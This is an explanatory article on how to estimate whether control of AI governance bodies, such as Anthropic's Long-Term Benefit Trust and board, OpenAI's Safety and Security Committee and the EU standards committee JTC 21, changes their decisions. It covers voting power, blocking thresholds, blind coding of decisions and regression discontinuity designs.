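# Estimating the effect of control over AI governance bodies on their decisions

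## AI governance bodies and who controls them

AI governance bodies are groups of people with formal authority over how organisations build, release or certify AI systems. They include the boards of AI companies, the safety committees of those boards, and the technical committees that write standards for AI products. Most decide by vote, and on many of them one group can gather most of the votes because it appoints most of the members, owns a share with special rights, or sends more people than anybody else. A group has control when it can secure the body's decision without anyone else's consent. Does a body that can stop an AI release or write an AI standard decide differently when one group controls it than it would have without that group's control?

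Many people already act as though control over an AI governance body affects its decisions. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set up a trust to choose most of its directors and predicted in its announcement that this would lead to "better decision making when the stakes are highest". Critics of European standard-setting count the committee members who work for companies and expect worse decisions. Both expectations are reasonable, but knowing who holds which seat isn't enough to confirm either. Anthropic acknowledged the uncertainty, describing the trust as an experiment and its design as a hypothesis.

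### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasted this with Twitter. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Elon Musk, he said, but Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing him would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse such an offer, so the choice of directors matters more.

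Two special shares determine who sits on Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the Class T share. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing, this share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The Class F share belongs to a company whose only members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share gives its holder any claim on profits. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both special shares remained in place after the listing. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic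 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the public shareholders cannot outvote either the Trust or the founders.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees choose directors, the directors oversee management, and executives and staff decide how to train and deploy Claude. The trustees do not vote on models and have no authority over strategy or daily management. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive and can only change the membership of the board that oversees him (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Anyone who wants to show that the Trust stopped a release or let one through therefore has to establish both that the trustees' choice of directors changed what the board wanted and that the board changed what the executives did.

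The Trust does not fully control the fourth of its four seats. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors outright and nominates a seventh, whose vote could break a tie. The board's nominating committee must consent before that seventh director can join or leave the board, and observers expect the founders to control the committee. Financial Express reported that Anthropic will use an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, so its nominating committee need not consist only of independent directors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also described one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. On a strict reading, then, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats without anyone's consent, which is too few for control. Its majority depends on a fourth director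 whom the founders could have rejected.

The seven founders can also remove the Trust altogether if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders join them, according to the NPR reporting in HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In that report, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagined a dispute over whether to hold a model back for two months of extra tests, in which founders and employees together neutralise the trustees' rights. thezvi likewise concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees would act through another class of share, Class E, which votes only on certain matters and almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity.

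Each founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so four of them normally suffice and no single founder holds the 50.1 per cent. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The arrangement can also lapse. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that, under the final prospectus, a transition begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not.

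Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. The newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose arrival Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

A right to appoint can also go unused. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held each board seat on 7 October, before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares had elected one. The Trust had the right to fill four seats but had only three directors, because one had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. loops inferred one of the three appointments by elimination. The Trust had therefore gone about five months without the majority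 it was entitled to, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie between its three directors and the other three. The Trust's founding agreement and a separate voting agreement were still secret then, and either could have further limited whom the Trust may appoint.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for letting the reorganisation go ahead. Under these commitments, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take safety measures, including halting a release.

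This power is far more direct than the Trust's, which works by changing the board and waiting for the board to change the executives. It is also narrower, because the committee has only blocking power, meaning it can stop a release but cannot order one. A group that dominated the committee could do little more than choose whether to slow OpenAI down.

The committee's members come from the Foundation's board, which also appoints the directors of the company the committee oversees. At the time of the reorganisation, the two boards shared nearly all their members. A committee like this one might never halt anything because the models were safe enough, because its members thought like the management they oversee, or because staff held back whatever they expected it to refuse. Outsiders can't yet use the committee's record to tell these explanations apart, because hardly any of them have seen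 it. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

The third body, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), belongs to no company. It is a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, and it drafts the technical standards that go with the European Union's AI Act. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as managing risk, using suitable data and allowing human oversight. The standards turn these requirements into procedures that engineers can follow. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and cited it in the EU's official journal, a company that complies with it is legally presumed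 to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. Companies may comply by other routes, but most will probably use the standards, so the people who write them have considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members, about 79 people, came from companies or consultancies. They would have a clear majority if each member had one vote.

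National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send experts to the committee to write drafts. The national bodies then vote on each draft, under weighted rules that give larger countries more say. A corporate majority among the drafters therefore doesn't give companies a majority of the votes. The 79 also don't obviously form a bloc, meaning members who vote together or answer to the same appointing party. For example, a cloud provider that sells general-purpose models and a manufacturer that puts them into medical devices may want opposite rules on who must test what.

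The worry remains, because the national bodies vote on texts that the drafters have given them, and whoever decides which proposals reach a vote can shape the result without voting (this is usually called agenda control). Companies also sit on the national committees that instruct those votes. The count is decent evidence of who took part, but to learn whether the standards came out softer as a result, we would have to know what a differently composed committee would have written.

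### Why the plain comparison misleads

The natural way to test whether control affects a body's decisions is to compare bodies under one group's control with bodies that are not, or to compare one body before and after control changed hands. Both comparisons can give badly wrong answers, as an example from a school shows.

Some of the pupils in a year group have a private tutor. In the summer exam, the tutored pupils average 55 marks and the rest average 65. This doesn't show that tutoring lowers marks by 10, because parents mostly hire tutors for children who have fallen behind. The effect of tutoring is the difference between the tutored pupils' average and the average they would have got without a tutor. That second average is the counterfactual, and no one ever observes it. If it was 48, tutoring raised their marks by 7, but without it they would have trailed the other pupils by 17. Those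 17 marks are selection bias, a difference between two groups that comes from how their members got into them. In general, the observed difference between two such groups is the effect plus the selection bias.

observed difference = effect on those treated + difference that would have existed anyway

In the school, −10 = 7 + (−17). The exam results supply only the left-hand side.

Random assignment removes the last term. Suppose thirty pupils want a tutor who has fifteen places, and the school draws names from a hat. The draw doesn't depend on who has fallen behind, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and the fifteen who lost the draw show roughly what the winners would have scored without help. Luck matters less with more pupils.

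Control of the three AI bodies was not assigned at random, and selection might have worked differently in each case. Anthropic's founders cared enough about catastrophic risk to design a trust and give it board seats, and the board then looked for trustees who understood that risk. If Anthropic turns out to release models more cautiously than a rival without a trust, its founders' attitudes might explain all of the difference. OpenAI's committee got its power while two attorneys general were examining the company, and that scrutiny gave the company reason to be careful whoever sat on the committee. Companies have the strongest motive to send experts to JTC 21 when a standard threatens to cost them money, which is also when they would fight hardest through national governments or the Commission. More generally, a group may gain control of a body because the body was already moving its way,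 and an appointing party often gets its majority when the members need the least persuading.

The bias can also make control look less beneficial than it is. If regulators required an independent majority only at companies with poor safety records, companies with independent majorities would look worse than the rest, as the tutored pupils did, even if the new directors were doing a great deal of good.

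Following a single body over time deals with some of this, since Anthropic this year is more like Anthropic last year than like OpenAI. But a before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changed, which is rarely true in AI. Anthropic went through at least four versions of its Opus model (4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5) before the listing, and a board that readily approved the first and hesitated over the last may have been reviewing a more dangerous product. Competition changes too. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked in La Nación whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their guardrails as they face more open-source Chinese models that answer whatever users ask. If Anthropic loosens a safeguard in 2027, a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the cause was its new shareholders or Chinese competitors. The effects of the listing itself are also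 hard to separate, because the founders' 50.1 per cent share, the public shareholders and the pressure of a daily share price all arrived within days of one another.

Even if control could be assigned at random, its effect would be hard to estimate, because most decisions would probably be the same whoever made them. Anthropic wrote that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in day-to-day business, and that it expected the Trust to concern itself mainly with extreme events and long-range issues. According to Kreps, the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. If that is right, a trust-appointed board and a shareholder-appointed board might agree on 49 releases out of 50 and disagree on one. Their approval rates would be 98 and 100 per cent, a gap that no statistical test could distinguish from chance with so few cases. The average effect across all decisions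 could therefore be near zero even if control made an enormous difference to the one that mattered.

Nobody appears to have published a causal estimate, with a defensible counterfactual, of how much one group's control changed an AI governance body's decisions. This is not evidence that control has no effect. The Trust has had a right to a board majority for only a short time, OpenAI's committee has had its present powers only since October 2025, and neither publishes the decisions that a researcher would need to count. Such estimates exist for legislatures, shareholder votes, courts, central banks and the expert panels that advise on new drugs, where decisions are frequent and public and chance sometimes settles who has the majority.

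## Defining control, the decisions and the comparison

Researchers studying an AI governance body, such as a company's board, first have to decide who counts as being in control, which decisions to look at, and what to compare them with. Studying a parliament is easier to start because researchers know what counts as a majority, have a list of the bills, and can look up each vote.

### Four things people call control

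The simplest kind of control is a majority of seats. A group with four of the seven seats on a board can pass anything that needs a simple majority, provided its members attend and vote together. The right to appoint the majority gives less direct control, because appointees can vote against whoever chose them and the holder of the right can leave a seat empty, as Anthropic's Trust did for five months. Blocking power is weaker still. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can stop a release but can't order one. Some people without a vote also influence the result, because they write the drafts or can create difficulties after a decision is made.

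The European Commission sways Europe's AI standards in this last way. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards, as the Commission told the European Ombudsman. They can neither vote nor draft, but in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against a checklist and pointed out the gaps. The Commission also decides whether to cite a finished standard, and so whether following it gives companies any legal protection. It has ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, won't satisfy the AI Act's article on quality management, partly because "risk" means something different in each. Experts who know this will presumably draft with the Commission in mind, and a researcher who counted only votes would conclude that it had no influence.

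A majority of seats gives a group control only under some voting rules. Suppose all seven members of a board vote, and a group with four seats always votes together. Under a two-thirds rule, a motion needs five votes, so the group cannot pass one alone.

| Seats the group holds | Simple majority (four votes needed) | Two-thirds rule (five votes needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no control, cannot block | no control, cannot block |
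| 3 | no control, cannot block | can block |
| 4 | control | can block |
| 5 | control | control |

Going from three seats to four gives the group control under simple majority but changes much less under the two-thirds rule. With four seats the group is still one vote short, and the group and the other three members can still block each other. The fourth seat does help a little, because the group now has to persuade one outsider instead of two. But a researcher who compared boards on either side of a bare majority, without noticing that they needed two-thirds, would wrongly treat the fourth seat as a change of control. Many bodies use one rule for ordinary business and a stricter one for changing their own charter, so the researcher should record the rule for each decision separately.

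### How much power a holding carries

A holder's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. If a company's three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes and a motion needs more than half, any two of them can pass it together and none can pass it alone. The shareholder with 2 per cent therefore has as much voting power as each of the others.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, measures power by how often a holder is pivotal, meaning that a change in that holder's vote would change the outcome. To calculate it, list every combination of holders that is large enough to pass a motion. For each holder, count the combinations that would fail if that holder dropped out. Then divide by the total for all holders:

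Banzhaf index of a holder = times that holder is pivotal ÷ times all holders are pivotal

Four combinations of shareholders can pass a motion here: A with B (98 per cent), A with C (51), B with C (51), and all three together (100). Each shareholder is pivotal in the two pairs that include it. Nobody is pivotal when all three agree, because any two would be enough. Each shareholder therefore accounts for two of the six pivotal positions and has an index of one third, so the one with 2 per cent has the same voting power as those with 49.

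Anthropic's board could work the same way. The Trust and the other shareholders elect three directors each, and neither side fully controls the seventh seat. If each set of three voted as a bloc, either bloc would need the other bloc or the seventh director to form a majority, so the seventh director would have as much voting power as either bloc.

A bloc's power also depends on whether the other members vote together. On a seven-seat board under simple majority, a bloc of three is never pivotal against a united bloc of four. If the other four instead vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no, the bloc of three decides the outcome in 14 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes (all except unanimous yes and unanimous no). A bloc of four always decides the outcome, so gaining the fourth seat raises the bloc's power from 0 to 100 per cent against a united opposition, but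 only from 87.5 to 100 per cent when the others vote independently. Two studies of boards where a bloc had just gained a majority could therefore both be right and still find very different effects, because one looked at boards with a united opposition and the other at boards whose remaining members voted independently.

The index's main weakness is its assumption that members vote independently and at random. Real directors agree with each other far more often than they would by chance. The index is best used beforehand, to work out which changes in membership were large enough to be worth studying.

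### Who can block an AI standard

The same kind of counting shows who can stop a European standard for AI. Under the 2026 internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC, the parent organisations of JTC 21, each of the 34 member countries sends one delegation to the committee and has one vote on the finished draft. For standards requested by the Commission, including those written for the AI Act, officials count the votes twice, once for all members and once for the 29 "Blue-type" members (the EU countries plus Norway and Iceland).

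CEN and CENELEC have different voting thresholds, and the threshold of whichever organisation leads the work on a standard applies. CEN requires yes votes from at least 55 per cent of the members voting, and the members voting yes must represent at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and at least 71 per cent of the weighted votes. Weights range from 29 for France, Germany and Italy to 3 for Malta and Iceland. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

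If all 29 Blue-type members vote under CEN's rule, sixteen must vote yes, because fifteen is only 51.7 per cent. Any fourteen countries can therefore block a standard, however small they are. A few large countries can also block one through the population test. The 29 have about 456 million people between them, so a block takes a little under 160 million. Germany and France have 152 million, which is not quite enough, but they can block if Austria joins them or if Italy abstains, since its people then drop out of the total. Blocking is harder for the big countries under CENELEC's rule. The Blue-type weights add up to 333 and a block takes 97, so France, Germany and Italy, with 87, need a fourth country such as Sweden.

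If the Blue-type members approve a requested standard, it passes even if the full membership has rejected it. If they reject it and the full membership approves it, the item becomes "pending", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*. The technical committee then tries to agree on advice, the organisations' technical boards look for consensus, and if they find none, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. Türkiye and the United Kingdom, two of the three most populous members, therefore can't block an AI Act standard. At most, their votes can help get a standard reconsidered after the Blue-type members have rejected it.

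The formal vote comes after several other steps. The committee works by consensus and takes a majority vote only when consensus fails. Its chair has no vote. A draft then goes to the enquiry, which combines twelve weeks of public comment with a national vote. If that vote is favourable and the committee accepts no technical changes, it can skip the formal vote. The committee can also transfer a standard between CEN's lead and CENELEC's by simple majority, which changes the threshold the standard must meet.

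These rules limit corporate experts' power to block a standard. Companies have no vote, so to do so they would have to win over fourteen national bodies, or three or four large ones. If they succeeded, there would be no standard, and the Commission could then write its own specifications, which it has said it would consider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. A credible threat to block might help companies more than blocking, because the drafters might soften the text to avoid a block, and the vote would then look like easy agreement.

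ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gives every country's vote equal weight. In August, ISO (2026) said that both a draft standard and the final draft need approval from at least 75 per cent of the national bodies casting a vote. If forty bodies vote, thirty must approve, so any eleven can block. In May, ISO (2026) had told its committees that a single rulebook shared with its sister organisation, the IEC, would replace the existing ones on 5 October, so studies of later votes should use the threshold in the new edition.

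### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A study of control needs a precise estimand, meaning the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Here it is the difference that a group's control makes to a body's decisions, averaged over a set of matters:

average effect of control = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

N is the number of matters, i stands for any one of them, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Yᵢ(1) is the body's decision on matter i if the group controls the body, and Yᵢ(0) is its decision if the group doesn't. Y has to be a number, for example 1 if a model goes out on the planned date and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a company has four models ready, and its board would release three on time under the Trust's control and all four without it. The differences are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the average effect is −0.25. As with the tutored pupils, nobody sees both values for the same matter.

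The definition of Yᵢ(0) needs to state who, if anyone, has control when the group doesn't. If Anthropic's Trust disappeared, the founders, with their 50.1 per cent, would presumably elect the whole board. The Trust's effect may be small compared with a founders' board, because the founders helped to create the Trust, but large compared with a board chosen by scattered public shareholders. Both comparisons are sensible, but a study that doesn't choose between them will probably estimate a mixture of the two effects.

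The set of matters must not depend on who has control either. A group that runs a board can keep awkward items off the agenda, and a study that covers only what reached the board will then miss the cases where control mattered most. A safer starting point is a list that would be the same whoever had control, such as every model the company finished training. The researcher also has to say which matters the average effect covers. If groups tend to take control when they expect a dispute, the average over everything the body could decide will differ from the average over the matters it decided while the group was in charge.

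A second quantity, easily mistaken for the effect of control, is the effect of a proposal passing. Researchers can estimate it well with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Lo Monaco, Momtaz and Vismara, in *Distributed governance and value creation in decentralized autonomous organizations*, applied this design to decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that run projects or funds on a blockchain. Owners of an organisation's tokens vote on proposals, and software can carry out the result automatically. The study covered 26,363 proposals in 457 organisations between August 2020 and March 2024, and compared proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Passing raised the return on the organisation's token that day by 4.7 per cent, or by 4.3 per cent among votes within five percentage points of the cutoff.

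I'd treat the size of that effect with some caution.

At least three quarters of the proposals passed unanimously and half drew four votes or fewer, so close contests were rare. The result was also more statistically significant with one type of curve than with the others Lo Monaco and colleagues fitted to the data.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not show how control affects decisions, because it measures how a decision affects a price. The same token-holders are in charge on both sides of the 50 per cent line, and the only difference is whether their proposal took effect. Close votes are also a poor place to look for control, because a holder with more than half the tokens who votes will win by a clear margin.

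The two effects can work together. Suppose control of one of these organisations raised the share of proposals that passed from 80 to 90 per cent, and the 4.7 per cent effect on returns held for the additional proposals. Control would then have raised the average return per proposal by about 0.47 per cent. The study provides the 4.7 per cent estimate, but a researcher would need another source for the ten-percentage-point increase in the pass rate.

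One member's vote has no effect on a decision unless that member is pivotal. On a board of seven members who vote independently and are each as likely to vote yes as no, any one of them is pivotal when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of 64 cases, or 31 per cent of the time. If each of the six votes yes nine times out of ten, the chance of a tie falls to 1.5 per cent. An extra seat may therefore change almost nothing on a board whose members usually agree, unless it gives a group its majority.

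### Which decisions to count

Approval is often the least informative outcome to measure, since most bodies approve nearly everything put to them. Delay can reveal more, because a board that never refuses a model might still hold one back for two months of tests. Measuring delay requires the originally planned release date, which companies seldom announce. Without it, a researcher can measure the gap between a company's successive releases, but a long gap may only mean that training went badly.

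A researcher can also measure the conditions a board attaches to a release, such as limiting it to selected customers or requiring extra monitoring. They can count these conditions or grade each one by how much it restricts the release. Grading takes more judgement, but counting would give ten trivial conditions more weight than one that keeps a model off the market.

For a standards committee, the wording matters most. "The provider shall test the system on data from every country where it is sold" creates a requirement, while "The provider should consider testing" on such data creates almost none. A researcher could compare drafts by scoring each clause on criteria from the Commission's review checklist: whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether others could reproduce its tests, and whether it applies to the product or only to the competence of the company that makes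 it. Tracing a change to the person who proposed it is a separate and harder task.

Matters that a body never considers leave no decision to code, so the researcher needs an outside list to check against. For JTC 21, that list can be the Commission's formal request, which covers articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act. The researcher can check which of these have a standard, which are late, and which the committee covered only superficially. For companies, a list of published models is a starting point, though it omits any model the company dropped without announcing it.

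Measuring all five outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If control affects none of them and the researcher tests each at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵, if the tests are independent). The usual remedy is to name one main outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence.

### Coding decisions without knowing who held control

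Turning documents into numbers takes judgement, and people's expectations bias their judgement. A coder who believes that trusts make companies careful will tend to read a vague paragraph as a safeguard if they know a trust was in charge. Coders should therefore work blind, as follows.

Someone who takes no part in the coding collects the documents, removes names, dates, signatures and anything else that reveals who was in control, gives each document a random number, and shuffles them. Two coders then separately code every document, using written definitions with examples of borderline cases. A third blind coder settles the disagreements, and the researcher publishes the original codes so that others can see how often the first two disagreed.

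Raw agreement between the coders can flatter them. Suppose each of them reads 100 decisions and marks 90 as "approved without conditions" and 10 as "approved with conditions". They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But they would agree on 82 by chance alone, because both choose the first label so often (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

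kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder marked ten decisions as conditional, but only five were the same. A study of control depends on the conditional decisions, so the definitions would need more work.

Blinding coders is hard when there are so few companies. A coder who reads "responsible scaling policy" will recognise Anthropic even if its name is removed, so such phrases must also be removed. A language model used as a coder may recognise a document from its training data. The simplest check is to ask each coder at the end to guess who held control. If coders guess much better than chance, the blinding failed, and the researcher should report that.

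Before looking at the decisions, the researcher should also fix the group, the date control changed, the voting rule, the alternative that Y(0) describes, the main outcome and the method of analysis. Registering this plan publicly, with a date, lets others check that nobody changed it later. A plan offers limited protection for past decisions, because anyone who follows AI already knows roughly what happened. It offers much more for future decisions. For example, a plan registered now for Anthropic's next ten releases would be quite hard to tailor to the result.

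### What the bodies publish and what they withhold

Coders can only work with documents that exist in public, and AI bodies publish their rules far more readily than their decisions.

| Body | Usually public | Usually withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | directors, who may elect them, safety framework, release dates | agendas, minutes, votes, abandoned releases |
| Company safety committee | members and formal powers | whether it ever stopped or changed a release |
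| European standards committee | work programme, draft at the enquiry stage, final text | minutes, working drafts, experts' employers |

For companies, the most useful public document is the safety framework, a policy that describes how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria were grouped into four dimensions, one of which was governance, including decision-making, audit and board-level oversight. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that matched the best company on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per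 cent.

For research on control, a more serious finding is that the frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. If outsiders can't tell whether the board, the chief executive or a committee decides, they can't tell whose control to study. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as large as pausing development. A board can follow a commitment that loose and still do almost anything, so checking whether the company kept such commitments would show very little about the board.

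These scores can't show whether control matters. Anthropic has both a trust and the highest score, but there are only twelve companies, and the founders who chose to create the trust might have made strong commitments without it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that their scoring involved subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from what it has written down. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, which makes their work a good model for coding, although the scorers could see the companies' names.

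Standards committees keep their deliberations private as a matter of policy. Under CEN-CENELEC's regulations, working documents should not leave the organisations involved. A country that votes against a final draft has to give its reasons, but the voting report goes to the members. A notice in the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) refers readers who want details of a current project to their national standards body because of the confidentiality rules.

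Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted JTC 21's members, asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's minutes. The Commission replied that it had neither. In July the campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked how many members represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities.

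The Commission had no official figures. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission did cite a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That is hard to reconcile with Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of 55 per cent from companies and consultancies. Part of the gap may come from how each count classified experts, since a self-employed consultant could be corporate in one and independent in the other. Without a list of employers, outsiders can't check either figure, so researchers can't yet say whether companies have a majority among the drafters, let alone whether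 a majority affected any decisions.

By the spring the dispute had narrowed to the agendas, minutes and membership. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, Anjinho pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in favour of public access to finished standards but hadn't decided on documents from the drafting stage. The Commission maintained that it had to refuse access to preparatory material because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

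Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made suggestions, which don't oblige CEN-CENELEC to release anything. The new Standardisation Regulation that the Commission proposed on 6 October may be more effective. It would increase transparency, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), but Parliament and the Council still have to consider it.

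Researchers at least have a finished text to study. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had cited the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. A working group convened by Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, produced the standard. A coder could compare the enquiry draft with the final version clause by clause and record where "shall" became "should" or the reverse. The comparison would show what changed but not who wanted the change, because the minutes and the experts' employers are still confidential.

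## Using close votes to estimate the effect of control

Suppose a group wins control of one body by a handful of votes, and a similar group narrowly loses elsewhere. If only luck separated the two, the second body's decisions show roughly what the first would have decided without the group in control. Chance separates the bodies much as the school's draw from a hat separated its applicants, except that nobody planned it. Political scientists have used close elections this way since the late 2000s, mostly to learn how much it matters which party governs. Outsiders can see very few contested votes for control of AI bodies, so nearly all the evidence comes from US states and cities.

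### How the method works

*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) explains the method with Turkey's 1994 mayoral elections, which Erik Meyersson had studied to learn whether Islamic parties in local government affected girls' schooling. Islamic parties won 12 per cent of the 2,629 municipalities in his data, and by 2000 a smaller share of young women had finished high school in those municipalities than in the rest. Selection bias may explain that gap, because towns that elect Islamic mayors are probably more religious to begin with. But among towns where the Islamic party narrowly won or lost, a larger share of young women finished high school where it had won.

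The running variable in a regression discontinuity design is a score that determines who gets control. In Turkey it was the Islamic party's vote share minus that of its strongest secular rival, and control switched at a cutoff of zero. Towns with different margins can differ in other ways, as long as they don't differ abruptly at the cutoff for any reason other than who won. More exactly, the continuity assumption is that the average outcome towns would have had under a secular mayor doesn't jump at zero when plotted against the margin, and neither does the average outcome they would have had under an Islamic mayor. If this holds, towns just below the cutoff show what towns just above it would have looked like under a secular mayor.

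The estimand is then the gap between two limits:

effect at the cutoff = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

X is the running variable, c is the cutoff, and E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among cases with a score of x. The downward arrow means x approaches c from above, and the upward arrow means it approaches from below. The result equals the average of Y(1) − Y(0) for cases exactly at the cutoff.

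Hardly any case falls exactly at the cutoff, so researchers estimate each limit from nearby cases, usually by fitting a straight line on each side. Suppose many committees have elected a chair, and the outcome is the percentage of draft rules each committee later made binding. Where one group's candidate won by 2, 4 and 6 points, the committees made 46, 48 and 50 per cent of drafts binding. Where the candidate lost by 2, 4 and 6 points, they made 38, 36 and 34 per cent binding. The averages are 48 per cent after a win and 36 after a loss, a difference of 12 points. But on both sides, the percentage rises by one point for each one-point increase in the candidate's margin. At a margin of zero, the line for wins reaches 44 and the line for losses reaches 40, so the estimated effect of winning the chair is 4 points rather than 12.

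The researcher also has to choose the bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff a case can be and still be included. Cases nearer the cutoff usually get more weight. With the common triangular weights and a bandwidth of 8 points, a case 2 points away gets a weight of 0.75 and a case 6 points away gets 0.25. Some early studies instead fitted a single elaborate curve to all the data on each side. Cattaneo and colleagues advise against this because such curves tend to fit well overall but badly at their ends, and both curves end at the cutoff.

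A wide bandwidth brings in more cases, but a straight line may miss a bend in the true relationship and give a biased answer. A narrow one reduces that bias and leaves fewer cases, so the estimate becomes noisier. The usual software picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance ≈ h⁴ × B² + V ÷ (n × h)

Here h is the bandwidth, n is the number of cases, B depends on how sharply the true curves bend at the cutoff, and V depends on how much outcomes vary there and how many cases lie nearby. The best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/5), so with 32 times as much data, a researcher would halve the bandwidth and have about 16 times as many usable cases.

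This choice of bandwidth deliberately accepts some bias, so an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, which assumes there is none, is misleading. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje, 2023) describes three remedies. A researcher can use a bandwidth narrower than the best one, so that the bias becomes negligible, or widen the interval to cover the worst bias consistent with the data. The most common approach in political science is the robust, bias-corrected interval, which subtracts an estimate of the bias and is widened to reflect the uncertainty in that correction.

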